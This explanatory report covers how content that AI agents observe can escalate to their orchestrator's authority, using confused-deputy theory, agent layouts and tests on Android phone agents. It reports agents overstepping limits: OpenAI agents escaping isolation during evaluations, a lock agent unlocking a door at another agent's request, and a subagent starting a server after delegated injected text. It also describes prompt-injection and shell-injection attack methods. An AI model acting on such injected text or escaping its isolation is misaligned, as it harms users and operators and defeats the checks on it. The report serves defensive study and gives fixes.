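# Privilege escalation from an agent's observations to its orchestrator

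## What are an agent's orchestrator and its observation channel?

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task for someone. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to find every mention of an event in recent emails and save a summary to a file. The model calls an email search tool, reads the results and calls a tool that writes files. The model only produces text, so ordinary software has to send it input, find the tool calls in its replies and carry them out. Developers call this software a scaffold or a harness, and *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) treats the two words as synonyms.

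Most agents split their work between an orchestrator and a worker. The orchestrator is the program that runs the agent's loop, sends requests to the model and holds the keys and settings. The agent acts in the worker, which may be a container (an isolated group of processes on a computer), a phone or a browser. The worker deserves less trust because it is exposed to whatever the task involves, including web pages, downloaded code and messages from strangers. The observation channel carries everything that comes back from the worker, such as screenshots, command output, files and network replies.

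The security problem lies in that return path, where data from the less trusted side enters a program with much more authority. The line between the two is a trust boundary, a point where data needs to be checked as it crosses. If an outsider can use that data to act with the orchestrator's authority, this is privilege escalation, because the outsider can then do things their own permissions do not allow.

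This split goes by several names. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the two parts the "brain" and "hands", and OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* calls them the "harness" and "compute". *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) uses "orchestrator" and "worker". It examines twelve open-source agents built for penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

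### One task through the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop runs in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the user's own computer. In its example, a user wants an architecture diagram added to the README, the file that introduces a software project. Although nothing about the task is hostile, the orchestrator handles the README's text at several points.

1. The orchestrator builds a prompt. This is a list of items, most of them messages with a role: system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority. The list includes the operator's settings, a note on the current folder and the user's request. Many coding agents also *load* instructions and configuration from the project folder at this stage, so worker data can get in before the model has produced a word. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, a study of 40 coding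 scaffolds, list "project trust" as a security mechanism for this reason: it is the setting that decides whether such files get in.
2. The model's reply contains a tool call, here a command that prints the README. The orchestrator parses the reply and has the worker run the command.
3. The worker returns the README's text. The orchestrator *parses* this output, matches it to the call that produced it and appends it to the list as tool output.
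4. The orchestrator *stores* the list and sends all of it again with the next request, so the README's text goes along with every later step. Once the list grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter one that stands in for the conversation. Anthropic's hosted agents also write each tool call and result to a session log, which outlasts the worker.
5. The next tool call changes the file, and its arguments may contain words copied from the old README. The orchestrator turns those arguments into an operation and has it *executed*, usually in the worker. Some tools run on the orchestrator's side, though. Pasquini and colleagues name memory operations and the starting of new workers as typical cases. In Codex, the sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool, and tools from outside servers have to supply their own protection.
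6. The model produces a closing message, and the orchestrator *displays* it. This counts as handling too, because terminals and web pages interpret some character sequences as commands.

A bug at any of these points lets the author of the README, who may be a stranger, influence what the orchestrator does. The same risk exists for agents that never read a README. Anthropic gives the worker a very small interface that takes a tool name and an input and returns a string, which is the simplest form of the observation channel. The orchestrator does not depend on whether a container, a phone or a Pokémon emulator produced the string.

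### What the orchestrator holds, and where it runs

OpenAI makes the orchestrator responsible for calling the model, handling approvals, recording the run and recovering it. An attacker would especially value three things the orchestrator can reach. Model API keys let anyone who has them run sessions at the operator's expense. Past sessions can contain passwords that users typed into the chat or, with penetration-testing agents, unpublished weaknesses in other clients' systems. Access to the host, the operator's computer, may include the ability to start containers, write files and run programs.

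Pasquini and colleagues point out that the worker needs none of this to do its job. Because code written by an agent can read whatever files and credentials its environment contains, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends that developers keep the application's key outside and give the worker a key that can only connect the environment. Anthropic stores tokens for many outside services in a vault, and a proxy fetches them when a call needs them, so even the orchestrator never sees them. That seems the better design where practical, since an attacker who reaches the orchestrator finds fewer credentials there.

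How far the worker is from these assets depends on the layout. There are three common ones.

The simplest design puts both parts in one container. Anthropic's hosted agents began this way, which made file edits direct and meant the engineers didn't have to design an interface between services. But the code generated by Claude, Anthropic's model, ran in the same container as the credentials. An attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment to steal the tokens and open new, unrestricted sessions with them. Anthropic fixed this by moving the orchestrator out of the container and putting the tokens where the worker couldn't reach them. OpenAI describes the single container as convenient for prototypes, but it is still used beyond them. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) reports that orchestrators often still share a container with the files they work on.

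In another layout, each part runs in its own container. A compromised worker's reach then depends on what the two containers share, usually a network, a folder or a credential. RedAmon, one of the penetration-testing agents, had separate containers but put the same internal key in both. Pasquini and colleagues found that this key gave access to the stored sessions of every user on the platform. They propose that the worker never hold any secrets.

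In the remaining layout, the orchestrator runs directly on the host, and the worker runs in a container or on an attached phone. This suits people who want an agent to use their own files and accounts. It also removes a layer of isolation, because whoever controls the orchestrator controls an ordinary program on the operator's computer. Some agents have no separate worker. OpenClaw, a widely used open-source personal agent, can run tool calls in a container, but calls outside the sandbox run on the host's command line with full access to files, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026). Three of the twelve penetration-testing agents had no operating-system sandbox.

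Some real systems combine layouts. *AgentDiscover* (2026) is a research system that runs coding agents to search for better solutions to a problem. Its trusted orchestrator sits outside the containers, and only the trusted side has the database password. But each coding agent runs its own loop inside a container, next to the files it edits, so each worker in the outer system contains a smaller orchestrator in the single-container layout.

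### Two ways across the boundary

Data from the worker can gain the orchestrator's authority by persuasion or by mishandling.

In persuasion, the content gets the model to misuse authority that the agent already has. The usual technique is prompt injection, in which text the model reads gets it to follow an outsider's instructions. The orchestrator becomes what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. The basic weakness is that a model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens (word fragments), and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that nothing in the stream itself separates the two.

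Message roles are the main attempt to restore the separation. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the roles in several companies' interfaces into three instruction levels, with system instructions at the top, user messages in the middle and tool output at the bottom. Providers train models to give higher levels more weight, and this helps. In one of the paper's tests, Codex with GPT-5.5 read a planted instruction to start a server that would let outsiders run commands. The agent inspected the server's code, recognised the danger and did not start it.

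Training cannot settle the matter, though, because useful agents also act on things they read while working. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to summarise one bug report, finds that it depends on another, and summarises both. The user is probably pleased. This differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how much it changes the task, but a model cannot reliably check the origin of a sentence in its context.

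Mishandling, by contrast, is a fault in the orchestrator's own code, and it can happen whatever the model decides. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes, for example, that a model's refusal has no effect if the parser strips it out, and that vetting an add-on achieves little if the loader runs its setup code before the permission check. These are ordinary software faults, but they matter more here because the faulty program can reach the command line, the files and the user's stored passwords, and because every component in the local agents that Zhang and colleagues studied runs with the full privileges of the person who started the program.

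The orchestrator of AppAgent, a phone agent, runs on a computer and controls the phone through a debug bridge, a developer interface for operating one device from another. To type text on the phone, the orchestrator pasted that text into a command line on the computer. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026) traces the flaw to the missing separation between text and command, which meant that the computer's shell, the program that interprets command lines, could run part of the text as a command on the computer. This could happen even if the model was only filling in a form. The standard fix is to start the bridge program without a shell and pass the text as plain data.

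If a model never followed an outsider's instructions, persuasion would fail, but the mishandling route would still work. Sandboxing the worker does not prevent mishandling either, because the faulty code runs outside the sandbox.

The routes can also combine. When He and colleagues included a request for delegation in the planted text, the Codex agent passed the instruction to start the server to a subagent, a separate model session with its own context. The orchestrator labelled the delegated text as a user message, and the subagent started the server, although it ran the same model that had refused before. The orchestrator's code had raised the text's instruction level, and the model then behaved much as it was trained to. The root cause was that the orchestrator lost the text's provenance, the record of where it came from, so a fix has to start with keeping that record.

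### What the attacker starts with

The attacker in this threat model starts out controlling something that the agent will observe, but has no account on the host, no keys and no way to edit the orchestrator's code or the user's request. For a phone agent, *Not an A11y* (2026) lists notifications, web pages, calendar descriptions, contact fields and screen elements that a person cannot see. For coding agents, Zhu and colleagues list project files, instruction packages, tool interfaces, stored memory and outside services. They also list direct input from the user, which is a different problem and which their benchmark leaves out.

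A stronger version assumes the attacker has compromised a worker and can run any code in it. The evidence suggests this assumption is prudent. Pasquini and colleagues placed booby-trapped programs, with no injected instructions, where penetration-testing agents would find them, and the agents ran them in 97.8 percent of 180 trials across six leading models. The researchers conclude that designers should treat the worker as malicious from the start. Penetration-testing agents are an extreme case, since they look for strange programs to run. The design assumption carries over to other agents better than the 97.8 percent figure, which should not be applied to, for example, an agent that books meetings.

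It also covers problems that no outside attacker causes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an untrusted component and argues that the surrounding system should block forbidden actions whether they result from manipulation, error or the model's own misaligned objectives. It gives the example of an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

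An attacker wants the orchestrator's authority or the ability to run code on the host, and the layout determines how many isolation boundaries are in the way. If the worker and orchestrator share a container, an attacker who compromises the worker immediately gets the orchestrator's secrets, and only the container protects the host. If they run in separate containers, the attacker must cross one boundary to reach the orchestrator and, if the orchestrator has no special access to the host, another to reach the host. If the orchestrator runs on the host, crossing one boundary gives the attacker both.

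## What does the confused deputy explain about agents?

The idea of a confused deputy comes from an accident with a compiler around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Like an attacker who controls a web page, the person who caused the damage had no permission to change the damaged file, but they only had to give its name to the compiler, which had that permission.

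### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Tymshare kept its compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Customers could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on how people used the programming language in a SYSX file called STAT. To let the compiler write to STAT, the engineers gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write any file in SYSX.

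SYSX also held BILL, the company's billing records. One customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system found that the compiler had permission and let it overwrite the records.

The check worked as designed, but it didn't help because it tested only whether the compiler was allowed to write the file. The customer had chosen the file and wasn't allowed to write it.

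Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds problems with all of them. The compiler couldn't refuse every file name in another directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't refuse all names in SYSX, because someone with legitimate access to that directory might want output there. Banning only BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to add each new one to the ban.

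Narrowing the licence to STAT would have saved the billing records. But Hardy points out that STAT needs protection too, and a customer could still have named STAT and ruined the statistics. An agent that holds only the authority its job requires can likewise be led to misuse it.

Hardy also stresses that the code for the debugging output was correct when its author wrote it. It became unsafe when someone later gave the compiler the licence. To notice the danger, that person would have had to review every case where the compiler wrote a file. Agent developers take a similar risk when they connect a powerful new tool to an orchestrator that already acts on names from outside.

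### Ambient authority and object capabilities

The compiler had authority from both the customer who ran it and its licence. Its designers intended it to use the licence to write the statistics and the customer's permissions to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority a request to the operating system relied on.

In *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), Miller, Yee and Shapiro use the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens for anyone entitled to pass. Under Unix file permissions, for example, a program asks to open a file, and the request succeeds or fails without the program presenting any credential. An orchestrator that a user starts from the command line usually has ambient authority over all of that user's files.

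Tymshare's engineers added a "switch hats" system call, which let the compiler state that it was opening a file on the customer's authority. A request for BILL would then fail. But some programs soon needed more than two hats, and the system also controlled access to things other than files.

Hardy came to prefer object capabilities, which are unforgeable references that name a resource and grant the right to use it. In this design, the compiler holds a capability for STAT from the start. For the debugging output, the customer hands over a capability for a file they can already write, instead of typing its name. A customer without access to BILL has no capability to hand over for it, and knowing the file's name doesn't help.

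Removing ambient authority isn't enough by itself. Miller and colleagues describe a program that holds separate keys but tries all of them on any file it is asked to open. It could still open BILL for the wrong person. Combining the file's name and the right to use it in a single reference prevents this, because the program then uses only that reference to open the file.

When a Unix program opens a file, it receives a file descriptor, a handle it can pass to another program. Miller and colleagues consider these handles nearly equivalent to object capabilities. An orchestrator could therefore open the file a user picked and pass the handle to a tool, so the tool never has to rely on a file path written by the model.

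### A formal condition, and an attack outside it

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, turn the confused deputy into a precise condition. They represent permissions as a set R of pairs, where (a, b) ∈ R means that a may access or influence b. A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a target and

(user, target) ∉ R, while (agent, target) ∈ R.

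The user here is the person who started the task and whose identity the system has confirmed. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee has no right to read the personnel database, but the agent does, because it also does administrative work. The agent should have acted with the employee's permissions.

Suppose now that a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and that the host contains a file of saved passwords. Who may read that file depends on whose computer the host is:

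| | User's own computer | Employer's server |
|---|---|---|
| Web page's author | No | No |
| User | Yes | No |
| Agent | Yes | Yes |

If the user asks for the password file on the employer's server and the agent provides it, the condition is met. On the user's own computer, the condition cannot be met for this file, because the user is allowed to read it. An attack is still possible there, because the page could contain text that gets the agent to read the file and send the passwords to the page's author.

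Siu and colleagues class this attack as indirect prompt injection because the page's author is not an authenticated user. Their definition requires that the agent followed an instruction from an unauthenticated source and that the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The second requirement excludes a lot of harmless behaviour, such as using the oven temperature in an online recipe that the user told the agent to follow. Reading a password file does not help summarise the page, so the example meets both requirements.

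The two cases need different fixes. Making the agent act with the user's permissions protects the employer's server from a curious employee, but it changes nothing on the user's own computer. David C passes on a stricter rule in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. When a model processes a party's content, its privileges should drop to that party's. Once the agent had opened the page, it would have the page author's permissions, as listed in the table, and could not read the file on either machine.

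Other authors use "confused deputy" more broadly. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies it to any agent manipulated by injected content into using its legitimate authority for an attacker's goal. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) adds to the permission test a requirement that the deputy use the privilege because of the request. Hardy's compiler fits this definition, and so does the agent that obeys the malicious web page, if the page's text counts as a request. The broad sense seems more useful for studying observation channels, where attackers rarely have an account on the system, but it should not be taken to imply that one fix will cover both cases.

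One of Siu and colleagues' own examples also poses a difficulty for their framework. A user asks an agent to order ingredients, and text on the recipe site specifies which payment method to use. The researchers call this a violation because only the user should choose how to pay, even though the payment serves the task. But their combined formula allows any action that serves the task, whatever the source of the instruction, so it would allow this purchase. The outcome depends on how finely one judges whether an action "serves" a task, and the framework leaves that judgement to an idealised function that real systems can only approximate.

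### Escalation measured against the task

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define escalation by what the task needs. For a user's query q, they assume a minimal set of actions, T_q, that would fulfil it. If an agent takes any action outside T_q, that is privilege escalation. Actions include tool calls, with their arguments, and messages to other agents. The paper lists five attack vectors:

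- direct prompt injection, in which a malicious user puts instructions into a query
- indirect prompt injection through the results of tools
- poisoning of a database from which the agent retrieves background material
- instructions in messages from one agent to another, which the paper calls confused deputy attacks
- unauthorised tool calls by unverified agents from third parties

Ji and colleagues demonstrated the agent-to-agent attack in AIOS-AutoGen, a framework for running several agents together. A search agent from an outside developer, with malicious instructions hidden in its system prompt, ran alongside an agent that controlled a smart lock. The search agent had no access to the lock, but it asked the lock agent to unlock the front door, and the lock agent did. Text planted in retrieved content could also lead an honest search agent to make the same request. The attack worked because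 the lock agent acted on another agent's message without establishing that the householder wanted the door open. The researchers' remedy is a monitor that follows the path of each request and can block the final tool call.

Another of their demonstrations shows why the definition has to include tool-call arguments. CaMeL is a defence that plans the order of tool calls from the user's request alone, so text the agent reads later cannot change it. A homeowner asked the system to give door access to a daughter whose ID was in a recent message. The system planned to read the message and then grant access, but an attacker had added text with a different ID, and the attacker got access. Both tool calls were right for the task. As at Tymshare, an outsider supplied a name and the system applied someone else's authority to it.

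The task-based definition covers the malicious web page on the user's own computer, because summarising a page never requires the password file. But answering the salary request does require querying the personnel database, so the query belongs to T_q and, on a literal reading of the definition, is not escalation. A system meant to stop both attacks has to check both whether the requester may have the data and whether the task requires it.

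The definition is also broader than the usual meaning of privilege escalation. An unnecessary web search would count as escalation even if everyone involved had permission to search. Ji and colleagues narrow the definition by assuming that agents overstep only when hostile input prompts them. They acknowledge that T_q poses a harder problem, since it comes from an imaginary oracle and is often unknown in advance.

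### Where the analogy breaks down

An agent can involve a chain of deputies, where Tymshare had only one. Suppose text on a web page gets the model to call a tool on the host, and the tool asks a local daemon, a background service with more authority than the tool, to start a program. The tool is allowed to make this request, so the daemon's check passes, just as the operating system's check on the compiler did. MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the fault as forwarding a request without sufficiently preserving its original source. That can happen at the model, the tool and the daemon.

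*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends keeping separate records of who passed authority to whom and where each piece of content came from. The system should check both records at every tool call, because an agent may be allowed to use a website or inbox that is also a source of hostile text. Siu and colleagues say that their framework, which includes the formal condition above, covers one agent acting for one user and does not specify how authority should move between agents.

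With several deputies, people can also disagree about which one to repair. The security company Quarkslab built a demonstration medical assistant with a tool that returned the record for any patient number the model supplied. A stricter system prompt stopped a patient who openly asked for someone else's record, but text hidden in a file still got the assistant to reveal it. Quarkslab fixed this by changing the tool to take the patient's identity from the login session. It concludes that the confused deputy is an authorisation problem, not an AI problem.

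That is convincing for one patient's access to another's record, since no wording can change who is logged in. It is less convincing for attacks on the logged-in patient, because hidden text could still get the assistant to retrieve and misuse that patient's own record without failing the session check.

Common agent software often lacks even the check on the tool's side. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All let developers restrict which tools a model can use, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are authorised. If a model calls a tool to redirect a payout, the software may confirm that the account number has the right format without checking whether money should go to that account. The model's call then in effect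 serves as its own authorisation. The fix is to check each value against a policy that the operator wrote and the model cannot change.

Mellafe Zuvic calls the restriction on tools "capability gating", but it doesn't involve object capabilities. A list of available tools is closer to ambient authority, because a tool the model names runs with the operator's authority, whatever text led the model to name it.

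Another difference is that the programmers of Hardy's compiler knew whose purpose each write served, because separate code handled the statistics and the debugging output. They only lacked a way to express it. A model reads the user's request and the web page's text together, and nothing in the resulting tool call shows whose request it serves. Letting the model choose whose authority to use for each call would achieve little, since injected text could also influence that choice.

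David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". In this view, developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) points out that classical capability systems rely on a program to look after its own credentials and to weaken them when it delegates work. An LLM agent can't be relied on to do this, so ordinary code outside the model has to hold the credentials and weaken them instead.

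The confused deputy analogy doesn't cover parser bugs such as the command-line flaw in the phone agent AppAgent, which involved no mistaken delegation. Hardy's compiler did what it was designed to do, but for the wrong person, whereas AppAgent's orchestrator did something its developers never designed it to do, regardless of who supplied the text. A perfect record of who had asked for what would not have prevented this, and capabilities would only have limited what the unintended command could reach.

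Such bugs also have a more complete fix. David C gives the example of SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries send the command and the text separately, which guarantees that the database never treats the text as a command.

Some faults in an orchestrator's code fit the confused deputy analogy. When Codex's orchestrator labelled delegated text as a user message, it forwarded a request without preserving its source, which is the weakness MITRE describes.

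### Who decides what a task needs?

Under the capability approach, the orchestrator gives an agent references only to the things its task needs. An agent summarising a web page gets the page and somewhere to put the summary. Injected text can still mention the password file, but the agent cannot open it without a reference, even on the user's own computer.

The main objection is that someone still has to choose the references. Tymshare's customers would have done this themselves when they picked an output file, but people who give an agent a one-sentence request expect it to work out the details, including what it needs to access.

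Letting the model choose brings the original problem back. Mellafe Zuvic calls this circular, because an injection that corrupts a tool call could equally corrupt the permission for it. A policy from the operator avoids the circularity, but no operator can foresee every task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that the authority estimated for a task can be too narrow or too broad. Both errors are easy to make in Christodorescu and colleagues' example of the linked bug reports. The agent could not have finished the job properly with a reference to only the first report. Access to the whole bug tracker would have let it finish, but would also have exposed every other report to whoever wrote the first one.

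*On Access Control, Capabilities, Their Equivalence, and Confused Deputy Attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) shows formally that capabilities cannot prevent all confused deputy attacks. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves a more specific limit for agents. A monitor that checks whether an agent may send something to a destination, but ignores what it sends and how much, cannot prevent leaks to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders. For example, a support agent has to be able to write to customers. If injected text gets it to include a password in a reply, the monitor allows the reply because the agent is permitted to write to that address. Stopping the leak also requires checking the message's content.

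## How can a debug bridge expose the computer that controls a device?

Restricting an agent's actions does little good if its worker can use the connection between them to get into the host. Many phone agents, such as AppAgent, depend on a debug bridge, so they are useful for studying this problem. Browser agents often use a similar interface.

### How Android Debug Bridge works

Android Developers' *Android Debug Bridge (adb)* divides the tool (ADB) into three parts. A client on the computer sends commands, a daemon on the phone runs them, and a background server on the computer finds connected devices and manages traffic between the client and the daemon. According to Android's *ADB Internals*, the client and server come in a single executable file, and many streams of data share one connection to the phone. Because the client and server both run on the computer, a bug in either one is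 a bug in the computer's software.

Through ADB, a computer can install apps on a phone, run commands in the phone's shell and copy files in both directions. Copying from the phone is called a pull. ADB can also forward ports, the numbered addresses that programs use for network connections. When a program on the computer connects to a forwarded local port, ADB passes the connection to a port on the phone. Reverse forwarding lets a program on the phone connect to a port on the computer.

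Android protects the phone from unknown computers. Debugging is off until the owner enables it in a hidden menu. When a computer connects by USB, the phone asks the owner to accept that computer's key, and only someone who can unlock the phone can accept it. A wireless connection requires pairing with a QR code or a six-digit code. The documentation doesn't describe any similar protection for the computer against the phone. That is reasonable if developers connect only phones they trust, but an agent's phone displays messages and runs apps from strangers.

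### Why agents use a developer tool

Assistants that come with a phone, such as Samsung's Bixby, have privileged access to the operating system, but independent developers don't. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* points out that Android also has no dedicated way for apps to take commands from an agent. Developers use ADB instead because it can capture the screen, tap and type. The paper attributes the resulting problems to the use of a developer tool as permanent infrastructure, not to ADB itself, because this use leaves the phone in a debugging state every day.

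In May 2026, Google fixed a flaw in wireless debugging that let a nearby attacker run commands on a phone without any action by its owner. MITRE's *CVE-2026-0073* (CVE numbers identify publicly known software flaws) attributes it to a logic error in the phone's check of the computer's identity. GrapheneOS's *Details on the May 2026 Android Security Bulletin* (2026), from the developers of a security-focused version of Android, describes the flaw as much less serious than its "critical" rating suggests. It affects only people who have turned on wireless debugging, and a reboot turns that off. People whose agent connects over Wi-Fi need to keep the setting on, so these limits protect them less.

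### From screenshot to command

Suppose a user asks a phone agent to check a train timetable from Tokyo to Osaka. The orchestrator, which runs on the computer, requests a screenshot from the phone through ADB. In most of the agents that the researchers examined, the phone saves the image in storage that other apps can use, and the orchestrator copies it to the computer. Some agents also fetch a structured description of the screen that gives the position and text of each element.

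The orchestrator draws numbered boxes around the buttons and fields. It sends the labelled image to a vision-language model, along with the task and a history of earlier actions. The model returns an action, such as tapping element 3 or typing some text. The orchestrator turns this into an ADB command, the phone's screen changes, and the loop repeats with a new screenshot. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete, an error stops it, or the agent reaches its step limit.

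An attacker can do little with a tap as long as the orchestrator accepts only a valid element number. Typing is riskier because the model can produce any string, including one it has just read on the screen.

That string may pass through two shells, one on the computer and one on the phone. According to Android Developers, the computer's shell strips a layer of quotation marks before ADB receives the command, so some text needs quoting twice. Since version 23 of Android's Platform Tools, the package that contains ADB, the ADB client has handled arguments the same way as ssh, a standard program for running commands on another machine. This change fixed many command injection problems, but it can't prevent injection in the computer's shell, because that shell interprets the line before ADB starts.

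### The test of five phone agents

*(A)I Sees What You Don't* tested seven attacks on five open-source agents: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. The threat model assumes that the phone's owner has installed a malicious app, which runs in the background while the agent works. The attacker can't modify Android, the agent or its model, and has no root access, which would give full control of the phone. One attack needs no permissions, while others need permission to draw over other apps, write to shared storage or act as an accessibility service (a helper such as a screen reader).

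The researchers used two phones, a Google Pixel 4 with Android 14 and a Motorola Moto G100 with Android 15, and a Windows 11 laptop as the host. They ran each attack 20 times per agent. All but two agents used the model their developers recommended. Qwen3-VL replaced Mobile-Agent-v3's model, which no hosted service offered, and GPT-4o replaced GPT-4V, which had been discontinued.

Three attacks targeted what the agent sees. One drew text too faint for people to notice. Another put text behind the phone's rounded corners, where it appears only in screenshots. The third displayed a fake login page. The other four attacks targeted the channels between the phone and the orchestrator. They altered stored screenshots, intercepted text on its way to the keyboard, read text through an accessibility service and ran commands on the host. Every agent was vulnerable to at least six of the seven attacks.

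The attack on the host is the most serious because it reaches beyond the phone to the computer that controls it. It worked against four of the five agents, in all 20 trials for each. Like AppAgent, the other three built a shell command by joining strings. Shells treat some characters as the end of one command and the start of another, so part of the model's text could run as a separate command. The researchers counted a trial as a success only if the Windows calculator opened on the laptop. An attacker could have run other programs instead, with whatever access the orchestrator had.

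The researchers also combined several attacks in a demonstration against AppAgent. The user had only asked the agent to open the messaging app WeChat and send a message to Alice. The malicious app altered a screenshot before it reached the model, the model typed text from it, and the laptop's shell ran a harmless command that created a file.

### What the differences between the agents reveal

The agents moved images and text in different ways, which makes it possible to trace each result to a specific piece of code.

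| Agent | How screenshots reach the host | How typed text reaches the phone | Command ran on host | App altered screenshot | App intercepted typed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppAgent | Stored file | Shell command | 20/20 | 19/20 | No |
| AppAgentX | Stored file | Shell command | 20/20 | 20/20 | No |
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | Stored file | Shell command, or broadcast for unusual characters | 20/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 |
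| MobA | Direct stream | Shell command, or broadcast for non-English characters | 20/20 | No stored file | 20/20 |
| Open-AutoGLM | Stored file | Encoded broadcast | No | 20/20 | 20/20 |

The attack on screenshots depends on a delay between saving the image and copying it. The researchers measured delays of 50 to 500 milliseconds, averaging about 210, which gave the malicious app time to change the file. MobA streams the image straight to the computer, so there is no file to change. MobA, AppAgent and AppAgentX all used GPT-4o, so the choice of model can't explain the difference.

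Base64 protected Open-AutoGLM's host. This encoding writes any data with letters, digits and a few symbols that are harmless in this position, so the text contained no characters that the shell would treat as special. The protection does not seem to come from a more cautious model, since Open-AutoGLM's model read the faint text in at least 18 of 20 trials at every level of faintness.

The researchers credit the encoding, but the code they print also shows that Open-AutoGLM starts ADB with a list of separate arguments, without involving the host's shell. Either measure should have been enough to protect the host, so the comparison can't show that the encoding was necessary. Encoding also helps on the phone, where a second shell still interprets the command.

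Open-AutoGLM's method created a different problem, though, because it sent the Base64-encoded text as a broadcast, a message that Android delivers to every app registered for it. Anyone can decode Base64, so an app with no permissions could read everything the agent typed, including passwords. Mobile-Agent-v3 and MobA used broadcasts only for characters that ADB's ordinary typing command couldn't handle, and the researchers chose a test task that included such characters.

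The command-line mistake also occurs outside these five projects. Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting adb-mcp package, versions* (2025) describes it in a server that gives agents access to ADB through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. The server inserted the name of the device to control into a shell command, so an attacker who could influence that name could run commands on the host. Checking only the text that an agent types would not have caught this flaw. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59834* (2025), it affected version 0.1.0 and earlier, and the developer has patched the code.

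### The proposed fixes and the limits of the study

The researchers say developers can entirely prevent the command flaw with the standard fix, which is to start ADB without a shell. They suggest rejecting suspicious characters only as a backup. This fix is the most important one for the host because it works even if every other attack succeeds and the model copies hostile text exactly. Developers still have to quote or encode the text for the phone's shell.

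The other proposals mostly protect what the agent sees and types:

- Stream screenshots directly, as MobA does, or take several in quick succession and check that they agree.
- Send typed text to one named component, or only to apps signed with the developer's own key.
- Increase the contrast of screenshots so that faint text becomes visible or disappears. The researchers expect only partial protection from this.
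- Check which app is in the foreground before and after each action, to catch a fake login page.
- Mask the corners of the image, which they consider a workaround for a hardware problem.

They also recommend asking the user to confirm risky actions, but the rule for what counts as risky has to depend on the action itself. If the model decides by looking at the screen, an attacker who controls the screen can influence that decision. Their proposal for the accessibility attack is less convincing because it concerns shared memory and temporary files, while the attack reads text that Android itself gives to accessibility services.

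The study shows that these attacks are possible, but doesn't present the success rates as estimates of how often they would work in everyday use. The rates are also imprecise, since 20 successes in 20 independent trials are compatible with a true rate as low as about 86 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This uncertainty hardly matters for the command flaw, because the shell behaves the same way every time the text reaches it.

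It matters more for the attacks on the agent's vision. In the trials with faint text, the agent only had to read a harmless sentence, and in those with text behind the corners it only had to recognise a command, so the results don't show how often an agent would obey hidden instructions. The demonstration also doesn't fully support the claim in the paper's abstract of command execution without privileged permissions, because the attack on AppAgent used two, for drawing over other apps and writing to shared storage. The researchers suggest that an image sent through a messaging app could carry the hostile text without any malicious app on the phone, but they give no trial results for this.

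All five agents are open source and run on Android. Commercial agents may have unpublished defences, and iPhones have different restrictions. People who install apps only from carefully vetted stores face less risk from this attacker. The researchers reported the flaws through public contacts and third-party channels because the projects had no dedicated way to receive security reports. Their paper doesn't record any fixes.

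### Two flaws in ADB itself

In the four vulnerable agents, the mistake was in the orchestrator, and ADB ran the commands it received. *android debug bridge (adb) reverse connection and directory traversal* (Rad, 2022) disclosed two flaws in ADB that could expose the host even if the orchestrator had no bugs. An attacker could exploit either flaw only if the computer connected to a phone whose ADB daemon the attacker controlled.

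CVE-2022-20128 affected the pull operation, which copies files from the phone to the computer. The client on the computer accepted file paths from the phone without checking that they stayed inside the chosen folder, so a malicious daemon could write files elsewhere on the computer. In Rad's demonstration, the user chose a temporary folder, but a file appeared in a system folder. An agent that pulls a screenshot at every step would give such a daemon an opportunity each time. OSV (2022), a database of flaws in open-source software, rates the flaw as high severity and lists fixes to Android's code from June 2022.

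The database lists those fixes by Android version, which could mislead someone running an agent. The faulty code is in the ADB client on the computer, so the operator has to update Platform Tools there; updating the phone doesn't fix it. According to Rad, version 33.0.3, released in August 2022, fixes both flaws.

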